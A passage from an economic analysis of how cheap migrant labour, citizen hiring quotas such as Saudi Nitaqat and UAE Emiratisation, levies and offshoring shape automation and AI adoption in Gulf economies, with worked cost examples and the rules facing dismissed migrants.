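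Studies of factories find the same relationship when the supply of migrants grows. Lewis's *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011) compared US metropolitan areas during the immigration wave of the 1980s and 1990s, using immigrants' tendency to settle near one another. Metalworking and equipment plants adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output where immigration had increased the supply of less-skilled workers faster. Lewis's earlier *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* used plant surveys from 1988 and 1993 and found a gap in automation even between plants in the same narrow industry.

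Mann and Pozzoli's study of Denmark deals most directly with robots. Between 1986 and 1998, the government assigned refugees to municipalities without regard to local economic conditions, and later migrants often settled where their compatriots already lived. Mann and Pozzoli used this settlement pattern to study robot adoption at about 3,000 firms. When non-Western migrants' share of a municipality's workers rose by one percentage point, firms there became 7% less likely to adopt robots.

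Some evidence is weaker or points the other way. Brunello, Lodigiani and Rocco found that an extra thousand low-skilled immigrants in an Italian local labour market raised manufacturers' profits by a little under half a percentage point but had no effect on productivity. In Accetturo, Bugamelli and Lamorgese's model, in *Welcome to the machine*, firms respond to a less skilled workforce by using more capital per worker. In the nineteenth century, machines often needed low-skilled workers to run them. Using data on US manufacturing from 1860 to 1930, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) found in *People and Machines* that capital complemented low-skilled labour more than high-skilled labour until about 1890.

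These results can all be right, because the effect of cheap labour depends on what the machine does. Cheap labour discourages employers from buying machines that replace workers, but it can encourage them to buy machines that need workers to operate them. A robot that lays bricks on its own is the first kind, and a crane is mostly the second.

The US and Danish findings apply best to Gulf building sites, factories and warehouses. They suggest that if a government restricted the supply of labourers, employers would use more machines where good ones exist and build less where they don't, and citizens' pay might not rise. The size of the effect in the Gulf is harder to predict from these findings, because braceros made up only about 11% of US seasonal farm labour in 1964, while migrants hold most private-sector jobs in the Gulf. The effect on invention probably matters less in the Gulf, because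 employers there can buy machines and software that companies elsewhere developed for larger markets.

### Has cheap labour slowed automation in the Gulf?

Unlike Californian tomato growers, Gulf employers have for decades usually been able to bring in more workers. Hertog argues that this slowed the adoption of technology. The Gulf economies have grown considerably since the 1970s, but output per worker has risen only slowly because firms expanded by adding workers. Similarly, Cote argues that policies favouring labour-intensive sectors may have held back productivity in Saudi Arabia.

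Hertog's main figure is that employees' pay made up 32% of the UAE's non-oil, non-government GDP in 2012, compared with 60% or more in a typical economy. Suppose a technology cuts the wage bill by 10% and output stays the same. Where wages are 60% of income, other income, mostly profit, rises by 15% (6 ÷ 40). At the UAE's 32%, it rises by less than 5% (3.2 ÷ 68). A Gulf owner therefore has less to gain from the same technology and may reasonably put the effort into something else.

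The wage share is weak evidence by itself. It would also be low if firms had already replaced most of their workers with machines, or if much of the economy's income came from property rents. The slow growth in output per worker makes the first explanation unlikely but doesn't rule out the second. The figure is also 14 years old and covers only one country.

Hertog also gives reasons why automation could speed up. Because Gulf firms adopted little technology in the past, many of their jobs should be easy to automate once automation is profitable, especially in construction. Foreign workers also rarely have unions that could resist a reorganisation. However, some customers may prefer to have people pack their groceries and carry their luggage. For those customers, a hotel that replaced its porters with machines would offer a worse service.

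Governments may also automate for reasons other than cost. Near East Policy Forum's *Artificial Labour Markets in the Gulf* argues that states with small populations, such as Qatar, have more reason to use AI on a large scale because it can reduce their dependence on migrants. Its example is a plan for 70 robots to sort mail at Qatar's postal company. A ministry that wants fewer foreign residents may accept a machine that costs more than the workers it replaces.

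### Why office software is different

Hertog's argument is about machines that are expensive compared with the worker, and it is much weaker for AI software. In the table, a robot costs three times as much as a labourer, while the AI service costs about a fifth as much as a clerk. Processing each additional invoice costs the employer little, and the firm doesn't need a new building or production line.

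Accepting lower pay may not save the clerk's job either. In the example, the employer spends 80 dinars a month on recruitment, housing and fees, so if the software could do the whole job for 100, the clerk would have to work for less than 20 to be cheaper. A labourer could cost less than the robot without a pay cut.

Hertog's examples support this distinction. He lists four Gulf sectors that new technology had already changed: government, through online services; finance, through online banking and automation; retail, through e-commerce; and transport, through ride-hailing apps. These technologies are mostly software, and they spread in the same economies where construction still relied on large numbers of labourers. Employment fell for both citizens and migrants in some of these sectors, while ride-hailing led more citizens to become self-employed drivers.

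Low wages can still delay a firm's adoption of software that has a large set-up cost. Suppose that connecting an AI system to a firm's records and testing it costs 20,000 dinars, and that the service then costs 100 dinars a month for each clerk it replaces. If each clerk costs 480 dinars a month, a company that replaces five saves 1,900 dinars a month and recovers the set-up cost in under a year. A small trading firm that replaces one clerk saves only 380 dinars a month and needs more than four years. If that clerk cost 1,200 dinars a month, as one might in a richer labour market, the small firm would recover the set-up cost in about a year and a half. Low pay therefore protects clerks' jobs most in small firms, and this protection weakens as software becomes easier to install.

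The result also depends on the assumed price of the service. At 1,000 dinars a month, an AI system would have to do the work of two clerks to break even, and low wages would again affect the decision to automate. Paying people to check the system's work has the same effect as a higher price, so a bank that needs a person to review every transaction may save very little, even if the software costs almost nothing.

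Use of AI in the Gulf was still limited in mid-2025, when Georgetown University described its immediate effect on the region's labour markets as small. Early projects included customer service and human resources, which are desk jobs, as the cost comparison would predict. Low clerical wages may have reduced the incentive to buy AI, but immature products or cautious managers could equally explain the slow start. This slow start also came before the AI agents of 2026.

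Migrant wages may change while this happens. Hertog notes that automation elsewhere could push down pay for low- and mid-skilled workers, so that more of them look for work in the Gulf and employers put off buying machines. San describes a similar feedback for AI: if it displaces workers, labour becomes cheaper, and there is less reason to develop more labour-saving AI. This could slow automation in construction, but probably not in desk work, because the clerk's pay in the example starts so far above the price of the software. Economic growth in migrants' home countries would instead raise migrant wages, since workers with better options at home would demand more to leave.

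### The Saudi levy

A levy raises the cost of employing a migrant without changing the cost of a machine, so it should encourage automation. In the example, an extra 50 dinars a month would reduce the number of labourers the robot has to replace from 3.1 to 2.4. For the clerk, the break-even share of the job would fall only from 21% to 19%. A levy large enough to persuade an employer to buy a robot may therefore barely affect a decision about AI.

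Saudi Arabia has removed part of this pressure. The government temporarily exempted factories from the levy in 2019 and abolished it for licensed industrial facilities in December 2025, according to Capital FM (2025). The decision covers only industry, although construction companies had also found the levy a burden. The government said it wanted to make Saudi factories more competitive and increase exports.

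Saudi Gazette's *What does Saudi Arabia’s decision to scrap the expat levy mean* (2025) suggests that factories could invest the savings in automation, among other things. A factory that previously lacked the cash to automate might do so. But without the levy, a factory also saves less for each migrant it replaces, so it has less incentive to automate.

The data after 2019 fit the weaker incentive to automate better. Saudi Gazette reports that industrial employment grew by 74% to 847,000, while industrial GDP grew by 56% between 2019 and the end of 2024. If the employment figure covers roughly the same period, output per worker fell by about a tenth. We would expect such a fall if the exemption led factories to add workers instead of machines. But this is far from proof, since the number of factories grew by more than a third and new factories may hire workers before they reach full production.

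Quotas add a separate cost because citizens usually earn more than migrants. For example, from April 2027, Saudi employees must earn at least 5,000 riyals ($1,333) a month for their employer to qualify for a state wage subsidy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to raise minimum supported wage to SR6k a month* (2026).

### Moving office work abroad

For desk work, an employer can keep the migrant, buy software, or hire someone to do the same job from another country. A remote bookkeeper in India or the Philippines needs no Gulf housing or residence permit, and the employer pays no levy. Hertog lists secretarial work, accounting, bank telling and paralegal work as jobs that both automation and low-cost offshoring are changing.

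If a remote clerk cost 250 dinars a month in the earlier example, the employer would save 230 dinars without automating. To break even, the software would then have to do 40% of the remote clerk's job, compared with 21% of the resident clerk's. Offshoring can therefore delay automation, though the clerk in the Gulf loses the job either way.

Levies and quotas can push firms to move work abroad by making local staff more expensive. Hertog expects that stronger pressure to hire citizens could reduce employment in the Gulf and increase it abroad where technology allows. He leaves open whether those jobs would go to the countries that now send migrants to the Gulf.

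A firm can also combine offshoring with automation by having one remote clerk check the work of software that replaced several others. Offshoring may preserve clerical jobs only temporarily. An employer can send a job abroad only if it can be done through a computer, and much of that work is the easiest for AI to take over.

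## How citizen hiring quotas change what firms automate

Nationalisation quotas encourage firms to automate migrants' work before citizens' work, even when citizens earn far more. But the quotas only partly protect citizens' jobs, because most are set as a percentage of a firm's workforce. Once a firm has automated some migrants' jobs, it can employ fewer citizens and still comply.

Three evaluations of Saudi Arabia's quotas found that they created jobs for citizens but substantially harmed firms and migrants. None measured automation directly, so the case that quotas change what firms automate rests mostly on theory and on evidence of how firms responded in other ways.

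### What a quota adds to the cost of a worker

A quota complicates the choice between a worker and a machine, because each worker also affects how many citizens the firm must employ. Suppose a firm employs N citizens at a monthly wage of w_N and M migrants at w_M, and citizens must make up at least a share q of its staff:

N ≥ q(N + M)

The quota's shadow price, λ, is what the firm would save each month if the government let it fall one citizen short. Hiring a migrant raises the required number of citizens by q. Hiring a citizen also raises it by q but supplies one citizen, so the firm gains 1 − q towards the quota. The effective costs are therefore:

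migrant: w_M + λq

citizen: w_N − λ(1 − q)

If citizens and migrants are equally productive and can do the same jobs, these two costs must be equal, or the firm would save money by replacing one group with the other. Setting them equal gives λ = w_N − w_M, the pay gap between citizens and migrants.

For example, suppose citizens earn 6,000 riyals a month, migrants earn 2,000, and the quota is 20%. The quota's shadow price is 4,000 riyals. A migrant effectively costs 2,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 2,800 riyals, and a citizen costs 6,000 − 0.8 × 4,000 = 2,800. A machine that costs 2,500 a month is therefore worth buying to replace a migrant, even though it costs more than the migrant's wage. Replacing a citizen with a machine that costs 4,000 would lose the firm money, even though the machine costs less than the citizen's wage.

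In practice, citizens and migrants often do different jobs. Suppose a building firm has 80 migrants on its sites and must employ 20 citizens, but has office work for only 12 of them. Automating the office work saves nothing, because the firm must keep 20 citizens anyway. Automating four site jobs saves 14,000 riyals, or 3,500 per job, because the firm no longer pays four migrants and can also dismiss one surplus citizen. The shadow price here is 7,500 riyals, nearly twice the pay gap.

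| Monthly saving from automating one post (riyals) | Wages alone | With the quota, if citizens can do migrants' jobs | With the quota, if they can't and the firm has surplus citizens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migrant's post | 2,000 | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| Citizen's post | 6,000 | 2,800 | 0 |

Most firms probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. In low-paid work, the evidence points towards the last column. *The Quest for Increased Saudization* (Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan, 2021), from Harvard's Growth Lab, reports that the number of migrants in Saudi social insurance records fell by about 2.2 million between January 2017 and June 2019. Saudi employment rose for only a few months in late 2017. The economy was weak at the time, but most of the migrants who left had also held jobs that few Saudis would take.

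The distinction matters a great deal for office software. In the earlier cost comparison, an AI service cost 100 dinars a month, or about 1,200 riyals, which is well below 2,800 riyals. A firm that can move citizens into migrants' jobs would therefore still automate a citizen's desk work. A firm with no other work for its citizens would not have this reason to automate.

For robots, the quota's effect on the cost of a migrant matters more. The robot in the same comparison cost a little under 7,500 riyals a month. To pay for itself, it would have to replace 3.7 migrants if only wages are counted, but 2.7 or 2.1 if the quota's effect on their cost is included.

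### Why automating migrants' jobs reduces the need for citizens

For example, a firm with 20 citizens and 80 migrants just meets a 20% quota. If it automates 30 of the migrants' posts, it has 70 workers left and needs only 14 citizens, so it can replace six citizens with migrants. Automating the posts saves 60,000 riyals a month, and replacing the six citizens saves another 24,000. The total of 84,000 is 2,800 for each automated post, as the model predicts.

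The firm could instead automate some of the citizens' work. While it employs more citizens than the quota requires, each citizen's post it automates saves the full 6,000 riyals. It could cut seven citizens this way, because it must keep at least 13 to employ 50 migrants. The quota would have protected all 20 citizens at first, but only 13 after the firm had automated some of the migrants' jobs.

Automating citizens' jobs first has the opposite effect. If the firm cut ten citizens from its original staff, it would have ten citizens among 90 workers but need 18. Replacing eight migrants with citizens would cost 32,000 of the 60,000 riyals it had just saved.

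A rule that requires a fixed number of citizens does not weaken in this way. The ten-person office described earlier had to employ four citizens, so it dismissed three migrant clerks. Under a 40% quota, it would need only three citizens among the remaining seven workers, so it could replace one citizen with a migrant clerk and save another 1,000 dinars a month.

Saudi firms have previously shed citizens they did not need to meet the quota. Between 2011 and 2012, the median firm whose staff were more than 20% Saudi cut that share by 8.4 percentage points, according to Lopesciolo and colleagues. Firms with a high share had shown no such tendency a year earlier, so the drop was probably more than a return to normal after unusually high figures. The quota had given these firms a reason to hire migrants instead, because rivals that fell short of it were bidding up Saudi wages and losing their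 migrant workers. Although automation did not cause the drop, it suggests that many employers would not keep citizens if automation meant they no longer needed them to meet the quota.

### How the rules compare in late 2026

**Saudi Arabia's general quota.** The current version of Nitaqat sets a firm's minimum percentage of Saudis with a logarithmic formula, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia's Developed Nitaqat Programme* (2026) explains:

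required percentage = m × ln(number of workers) + c

The software vendor Noqta explains that m and c vary by line of business and compliance band, and that c also changes each year. Because the required percentage of citizens rises with the size of the workforce, a firm that automates migrants' jobs needs a slightly smaller percentage of citizens in a smaller workforce.

Noqta's worked example is an IT infrastructure firm with 100 workers, 25 of them Saudi. In 2026, about 34.4% of its workers must be Saudi. To comply by hiring, the firm needs 16 more Saudis, not ten, because each new employee raises both the headcount and the required percentage. By the same formula, it could also comply by automating about 25 migrants' jobs and hiring nobody.

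The smooth formula replaced quotas that rose in sudden steps. In its guide to the change, the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development says the old requirement discouraged growth because it jumped when a firm went from 499 to 500 workers. The jump also rewarded firms just above the threshold for automating a few jobs. In 2011 a wholesale or retail firm needed 24% Saudis if it had 500 workers but only 17% if it had 499, according to the quota bands in Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan's *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (2021). Automating one migrant's job could therefore cut the requirement from 120 Saudis to 85, an incentive that the smooth formula removes.

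Higher citizen hiring requirements took effect in most sectors in April 2026 under the current phase of Nitaqat, according to Vialto Partners' *Next phase of Developed Nitaqat Programme* (2026). The ministry now assesses a firm's branches in the same line of business together. A company that automates migrants' jobs in one city can therefore employ fewer citizens in another.

Yearly quota increases help protect citizens who would otherwise become surplus to the quota when a firm automates. If the quota in the earlier example rose from 20% to 28%, the firm that had automated 30 migrants' posts would again need all 20 of its citizens to meet it. A similar firm that had not automated would have to replace eight migrants with citizens, at a cost of 32,000 riyals a month. Rising quotas therefore give firms another reason to automate migrants' jobs.

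A Saudi firm's Nitaqat band determines whether it can sponsor visas, renew work permits and bid for government contracts, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia’s Nitaqat 2026 Update*. For a firm that depends on migrants, missing the quota could cost much more than the wages of the citizens it would have to hire to meet it.

The UAE's citizen hiring policy, Emiratisation, applies mainly to skilled work. Under rules announced in 2022, private firms with at least 50 workers had to raise Emiratis' share of skilled posts by two percentage points a year, to 10% by the end of 2026. A firm that misses the target pays a monthly charge for each missing Emirati. The charge began at 6,000 dirhams and was due to rise by 1,000 a year, to 10,000 (about $2,700) for 2026.

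The charge caps the shadow price, because a firm can pay it instead of hiring a citizen. With a 10% target and a charge of 10,000 dirhams a month, automating a skilled migrant's post saves up to 1,000 dirhams a month on top of the wage. Automating an Emirati's skilled post can add up to 9,000 dirhams a month in charges, so a firm just meeting the target would gain little by replacing an Emirati who earns 10,000. Automating a labourer's job doesn't change the target unless it takes the firm below 50 workers. The UAE rule therefore gives firms more reason to automate the jobs of migrant accountants and engineers, but not those of cleaners or builders.

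**Quotas for particular occupations.** Saudi Arabia also sets quotas within occupations, and it announced several more in 2026:

- 50% in 17 finance professions, for firms with at least two people in those jobs, with a grace period of six months (Diaaeddine's *Saudi Arabia mandates 50% localization in 17 financial professions* (2026) and Nagraj's *Saudi Arabia tightens rules to boost employment of citizens in finance jobs* (2026))
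- 70% in project management from February 2027 (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to impose 70% localization on project management roles* (2026))
- 35% in 94 technical engineering jobs from May 2027, for firms with at least five people in them (Al-Eqtisadiah's *توطين 35% من 94 مهنة فنية هندسية في القطاع الخاص السعودي* (2026))

Under these rules, automating a migrant's job helps a firm meet a quota only if the job is in the occupation that quota covers. A firm with five Saudi and five migrant finance staff meets the 50% quota exactly. If it automates four of the migrants' jobs, it needs only three Saudis in finance, but automating a driver's job would not change that requirement. Because of the size limits, the requirement can also change abruptly, as it could under the old Nitaqat. A firm with five engineering technicians needs two Saudis among them, but if it automates one migrant's job, it has four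 technicians and the quota no longer applies.

Reserving an occupation entirely for citizens can expose them to automation instead of protecting them. Suppose a firm must pay a Saudi clerk 6,000 riyals a month for a reserved job in administrative services that a migrant would do for 2,000. Software priced at 3,000 a month would be worth buying to replace the Saudi, but not to replace the migrant. Dismissing the Saudi does not break the occupational rule, because Saudis still hold all the remaining posts.

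The general quota may still protect the clerk's job. If the firm has no more citizens than the quota requires, dismissing the clerk saves at most 2,800 riyals in the example, which is less than the software costs. Clerks in reserved jobs are therefore most at risk in firms that comfortably exceed the general quota, including firms that have already automated much of their migrants' work.

| Rule | Automating a migrant's post | Automating a citizen's post |
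| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi general quota | Eases compliance | Tightens it, unless the citizen moves to another post |
| UAE skilled-post target | Eases it if the post is skilled, otherwise usually no effect | Tightens it if the post is skilled |
| Partial quota for an occupation | Eases it only within that occupation | Tightens it |
| Occupation reserved for citizens | No effect, since migrants hold no posts | No effect on this rule, but tightens the general quota |

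### What happened under the first Saudi quotas

When Nitaqat began in 2011, it sorted firms with at least ten workers into four colour bands. Green and platinum firms met the quota and got visas more easily. Within eight months, yellow and red firms could no longer renew their migrant workers' visas, and those workers could move to a green or platinum firm without their employer's consent.

Peck (2017), in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?*, used government records on every private firm to study the first 16 months of Saudi Arabia's hiring quota. Peck looked for a sudden bend in the results at the cutoff, which would point to the quota as the cause, because firms further below it had to make larger changes and firms above it had to make none. Firms just below the cutoff hired about one extra Saudi for every four they needed to meet the quota. To estimate the total effect, Peck also compared firms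 below the quota (yellow and red) with firms above it (green) of similar size in the same industry.

| Estimated effect by October 2012 | Change | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudis employed at existing firms | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
| Saudis employed at new firms | +30,000 | +15,000 to +45,000 |
| Migrants employed at existing firms | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
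| Total employment at existing firms | −948,000 | −1,204,000 to −693,000 |
| Number of firms | −11,000 | −12,000 to −9,000 |

Peck estimated each row separately, so the rows for citizens and migrants do not add up exactly to the total. The losses are relative to what would have happened without the quotas. The number of migrants in the private sector still grew by 467,000 over the period, but it would have grown by much more. When new firms are included, migrants lost about nine jobs for every job that citizens gained. The estimate for existing firms is so imprecise that citizens may have gained no jobs there.

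The quotas raised the share of firms that closed from 19% to 28%. The extra closures were concentrated among firms that had employed no Saudis, which suggests that hiring a first Saudi is especially costly. The closure figures may include some firms that merged or fell below ten workers, although Peck found no sign that many had shrunk to escape the rules.

The fall in migrant employment is much larger than the simple model predicts from the pay gap alone. Peck attributes it mainly to the visa restrictions on firms that missed the quota. In that respect, Nitaqat resembled the end of the Bracero programme in the US, where farms lost their migrant workers and adopted machines if suitable ones existed. A small Saudi trading company that lost its clerks in 2011 had few machines to replace them, so it could hire Saudis, shrink or close. A similar company in 2026 could also buy an AI service. The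 same quota might therefore close fewer firms today and lead to more automation.

Cortés and colleagues studied non-oil exporters, which tend to be larger and more productive than other firms. They compared firms below the quota with those above it in the year after July 2011. Firms below the quota increased their Saudi staff by about 35% and cut their migrant staff by about 15%. Their wage bills rose by 9% even though their total workforce shrank by 6% to 7%. They were 1.5 percentage points more likely to close, and those that survived were 7 percentage points more likely to stop exporting. Among firms that kept exporting, the value of exports fell by 11% to 13%, though that estimate is imprecise.

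These results are an indirect test of whether firms automated. If firms had replaced migrants with effective machines, exports per worker should have risen. The estimates are negative, though too imprecise to show that exports per worker fell. Lopesciolo and colleagues also find that output per worker outside the oil sector stagnated in the 2010s. Saudi firms therefore probably did not automate much in response to the first quotas, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond now that office software is cheap and capable.

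Some of the effects on exporters grew over time, and by 2015 the relative fall in migrant employment had nearly doubled. Firms may have been gradually replacing migrants with machines, but a levy on migrants that Saudi Arabia had introduced by then may also have contributed. Cortés and colleagues leave the study of changes in technology to later research.

### How large the shadow price may be

In *The Quest for Increased Saudization*, Lopesciolo and colleagues use the subtitle's term "shadow price" to mean the wider costs of the policy, including lower productivity and firm closures. They give no figure for it.

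The model can be used to make a rough estimate of the shadow price. From about 2013, a Saudi had to earn at least 3,000 riyals a month to count fully towards the quota. Cortés and colleagues put that at around 3.5 times the median migrant's wage, which implies that the median migrant earned about 860 riyals. If the two workers were equally productive, the shadow price was the difference in their pay, or roughly 2,100 riyals a month. It would be higher if the Saudi had less experience or if the firm had no useful work for a citizen.

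Before Saudi Arabia introduced its Nitaqat hiring quotas, the median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median migrant, but Cortés and colleagues found that the gap shrank to 89% within detailed occupations. *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*, a Boston University summary of their research, reports that a migrant earned only 11% of what a Saudi earned in the same occupation. That would make the gap larger within occupations than overall, so the 11% figure probably comes from a misreading of the 89%.

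The government is about to raise the shadow price further. A Saudi will have to earn 5,000 riyals to count fully toward the quota, and the threshold will rise to 6,000 one year later, according to EconoTimes' *Saudi Arabia Will Raise Nitaqat Wage Thresholds to SR5,000 and SR6,000* (2026). The government announced a threshold of 4,000 in 2020. With a migrant wage of 2,000 and a 20% quota, going from 4,000 to 6,000 doubles the shadow price from 2,000 to 4,000 riyals and raises the effective cost of a worker from 2,400 to 2,800. Firms that were undecided about automating a migrant's job would have more reason to do it.

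### Citizens hired only to fill the quota

A firm can also comply by putting citizens on the payroll without giving them real work. In the earlier example, a firm that needs 100 workers pays 280,000 riyals a month for 20 citizens and 80 migrants. It could instead employ 100 migrants and register 25 citizens who do nothing. This is cheaper if each citizen accepts less than 3,200 riyals a month.

Many observers believe that firms hire some Saudis in name only to meet the quota, though nobody has a reliable count. Hertog writes in *Can We Saudize the Labor Market without Damaging the Private Sector?* that many of the jobs "appear to be unproductive or not even real". In a survey that Cortés and colleagues cite, most employers admitted hiring Saudis just to fill the quota. Saudi wages also clustered at exactly the minimum needed for a worker to count toward the quota, first 1,500 riyals and then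 3,000. Nominal hiring would produce this clustering, but so would an ordinary minimum wage.

Evidence is mixed on how many of the jobs recorded for women are real. Miller, Peck and Seflek looked for workers whose careers seemed frozen, with little wage growth and no change of job or occupation. They found little evidence that such workers became much more common after Nitaqat began, or that the increase was larger among women. Lopesciolo and colleagues cite that result, but also report that comparing payroll records with the labour force survey showed that a significant percentage of women recorded as employed had jobs only on paper. Both findings could be true if nominal hiring was already common before Nitaqat, but the number of real jobs remains uncertain.

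The government has tried to stop firms from hiring Saudis only on paper. Since April 2026, a Saudi counts toward a firm's quota only if the firm has documented the contract on the state's Qiwa platform, according to EIG Law's *Saudi Arabia Saudization Updates*. This makes it harder to register someone without their knowledge, but a documented contract doesn't prove that the person has real work to do. Higher pay thresholds should discourage the practice more, provided that firms pay the wages they report.

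AI could leave some citizens employed in name only. Suppose a firm buys software to replace its migrant clerks, and the software can also do the work of a Saudi clerk in the same office. If the firm needs the Saudi clerk to meet its quota and has no other work to offer, it may keep paying the salary. The clerk would keep the income but lose the work and the chance to gain experience, and official employment figures would show no job loss. The employer would bear the cost, much as if the government had ordered it to pay an unemployment benefit.

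### Gains that may last

The case for quotas is that they can change how firms recruit even after the initial pressure has passed. Before Nitaqat, 74% of Saudi private firms employed no Saudis, so they had little experience recruiting Saudis and few contacts who could recommend them. A firm has to solve these problems only once. Peck expected experience and training to make Saudi workers more valuable over time.

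There is some evidence for this. Demand rose for Saudis who had already worked in private firms, and their median pay increased by between 22% and 30% from 2011 to 2012, depending on education. Exporters that had been below the quota also kept their early gains in Saudi employment, which grew considerably more between 2011 and 2015 than it did at exporters above the quota. Lopesciolo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the costs eventually outweighed the benefits, because most of the gain in employment came in about the first 16 months and many of the new jobs were in low-wage industries.

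Official totals are a poor guide to how many jobs the quotas created. The ministry credits the phase of Nitaqat that began in 2022 with more than 550,000 Saudi jobs, according to Zawya, while Jadwa Investment puts the number at about 353,000. Neither figure separates the effect of the quotas from that of a growing economy. In Peck's analysis, Nitaqat accounted for only 37% of the increase in Saudi staff at existing firms in 2011 and 2012.

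Women's employment is the strongest example of a lasting gain. At the time, Saudi law required separate workspaces and entrances for women, which made the first female employee expensive. Miller, Peck and Seflek argue that quotas pushed firms to pay these one-off costs. At exporters below the quota, women's share of Saudi staff more than doubled relative to the level at comparable firms, though from only about 2%. Nationally, the share of working-age Saudi women with a job rose only from 7% to 9% between 1999 and 2011, then reached 14% by 2017.

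Women's unemployment fell from just under 30% around 2020 to a record low of 9% in early 2026, a figure that The Middle East Observer's *Saudi Arabia Leads GCC into Next Phase of Workforce Nationalisation* (2026) also reports. Most of the drop came long after the first quotas, so economic growth and wider social reforms probably explain much of it.

AI puts some of these gains at risk because quotas steered many citizens into office work. Clerks in construction companies made up 5.5% of Saudis entering private employment in 2010 and 13.5% in 2012. More than half of the Saudi women in private firms later held jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. Their employers may still need them to meet the quota, but will need fewer citizens if they also automate migrants' jobs and the government does not raise the required percentage.

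## What happens when migrant workers lose their jobs

A Gulf economy can lose many migrant jobs with little visible unemployment, because most migrants who lose a job must find another employer within a few months or leave the country. Two studies of Qatar treat this as an advantage in adopting AI. The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence notes that many countries hesitate to adopt AI because displaced workers are expensive to retrain and may cause social disruption. It argues that a trade-off between growth and equality is "unlikely to hold in Qatar", where 95% of the workforce is expatriate and turnover is high. Yuan says more cautiously that a mostly expatriate workforce gives Qatar more flexibility to adjust as AI spreads.

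Employers and the state mostly avoid the losses when migrant workers lose their jobs, because a firm can let contracts run out and a government pays no benefits to people who have left. But the workers are still poorer, and their departure can make the host country's statistics look better. Suppose four citizens earn 1,400 dinars a month and six migrants earn 300, for an average of 740. If software replaces three of the migrants and they go home, average pay rises to 929 dinars, although nobody got a raise, and unemployment stays at zero.

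The claim also assumes that migrants leave when their jobs disappear. Some do, but others stay on without pay, and in West Germany in the 1970s many settled permanently.

### From dismissal to departure in the UAE

The UAE has the most developed rules for migrants who lose their jobs. Its *Federal Decree by Law No. (33) of 2021 Concerning Regulating Labour Relations* (2021) allows an employer to end a contract for any legitimate reason with 30 to 90 days' notice on full pay. During the notice period, the worker may take one unpaid day a week to look for another job.

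A migrant who loses their job after at least a year's service receives end-of-service pay. This is 21 days' basic wage for each of the first five years and 30 days' for each later year, up to a total of two years' wages. The employer must also pay for the journey home, unless the worker joins another employer or was responsible for the dismissal.

Most private-sector workers, both citizens and migrants, must also buy unemployment insurance. The insurance pays 60% of salary for three months but excludes domestic workers and people on temporary contracts, according to the UAE government's *Unemployment Insurance scheme*. Gulf News' *90 per cent enrolment recorded in UAE unemployment insurance scheme* adds that payments are based on basic salary and that claimants must have subscribed for 12 consecutive months. The monthly maximum is 10,000 or 20,000 dirhams, depending on the worker's category,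 and workers can claim at most 12 months' compensation over a career in the UAE.

A clerk who earns 4,500 dirhams a month, including a basic wage of 3,000, and loses the job after five years would receive 10,500 dirhams in end-of-service pay (105 days' basic wage) and 5,400 from insurance. Together, these equal about three and a half months of the clerk's former pay. After one year's service, the total would be 7,500 dirhams, or less than two months' pay. A clerk dismissed after ten months would normally get neither payment.

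The table shows the deadlines for a worker in Dubai whose employer cancels the residence permit on the last day of the job.

| Days after the job ends | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | The employer must have paid all wages and end-of-service pay |
| 30 | The worker must leave company housing, unless the employer agrees otherwise, and must have claimed the insurance |
| 60 | The usual grace period for staying in the country ends |
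| About 90 | The three months of insurance compensation end |

The 60-day figure comes from *Cancellation of all types of residence permits*, published by GDRFA Dubai, the emirate's immigration authority. Some categories of resident get longer, up to six months, according to the UAE government's *General provisions for the residence visa*. Anyone who overstays owes 50 dirhams a day. For the clerk in the example, that is 1,500 dirhams a month, a third of the lost salary.

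Under these deadlines, the clerk may need to rent a room for the second month and may have to leave the country before the third month of compensation. The Dubai government's *Involuntary loss of employment* rules require claimants to be in the country, so the clerk could lose part of the money by going home early.

Employers also keep some control after a dismissal. A worker can't claim the insurance while an employer's complaint that they were absent from work is open, and a migrant who was absent without a legitimate reason can't get another work permit for a year. To cancel a work permit, the company must submit a letter in which the worker confirms receiving all wages and benefits. A worker in a hurry to start a new job may sign it before being paid.

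The UAE's unemployment insurance had compensated only 17,758 people by the time about 88% of eligible private-sector workers had joined, according to Rasheed's *Nearly 18,000 workers received payouts through UAE unemployment insurance scheme*. A separate programme, which covers wages and other entitlements that employers fail to pay, had paid more than 44,000 workers by June 2026, according to Gulf News' *More than 44,000 workers received compensation under the Workers Protection Programme* (2026).

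### Shorter deadlines and weaker insurance elsewhere

Saudi Arabia also gives migrants whose contracts have ended 60 days to transfer to a new employer, sign a new contract with the old one or leave the country, according to Qayum, Maqbool and Mustafa (2025), in *Saudi Arabia grants expat workers 60 days*. If the worker does none of these in time, the state's Qiwa platform automatically marks them as absent and notifies the interior ministry.

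A recent arrival may have fewer options. In its guidance on absent workers, the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development (2022) allowed a transfer only if the worker had entered the country more than 12 months earlier. Others could only leave. A migrant who lets a final exit visa expire before leaving must pay a fine, according to KPMG's *Flash Alert 2026-164* (2026).

Citizens and migrants in Bahrain each pay 1% of their wages into an unemployment fund, but migrants get almost nothing back. An unemployed citizen gets 150 or 200 dinars a month for up to nine months. A migrant gets 60% of basic wage for 30 days, and only if the dismissal was arbitrary or illegal, according to *Unemployment benefit is for citizens only* (Ministry of Labour and Social Development, Bahrain, 2020). A migrant whose employer gives proper notice and replaces the job with software would probably get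 nothing.

From 2018 to October 2020, migrants in Bahrain paid 57.5 million dinars into the unemployment fund, and 31 of them received a total of 20,117 dinars, or about one dinar for every 2,900 paid in. These figures come from *Bahrain's migrants pay into unemployment funds but rarely access benefits* (2022), by the advocacy group Migrant-Rights. The group found that setting up a claim often took up to two months, but migrants had 30 days to find a new employer or leave the country. The few who received benefits probably had residence through a family member.

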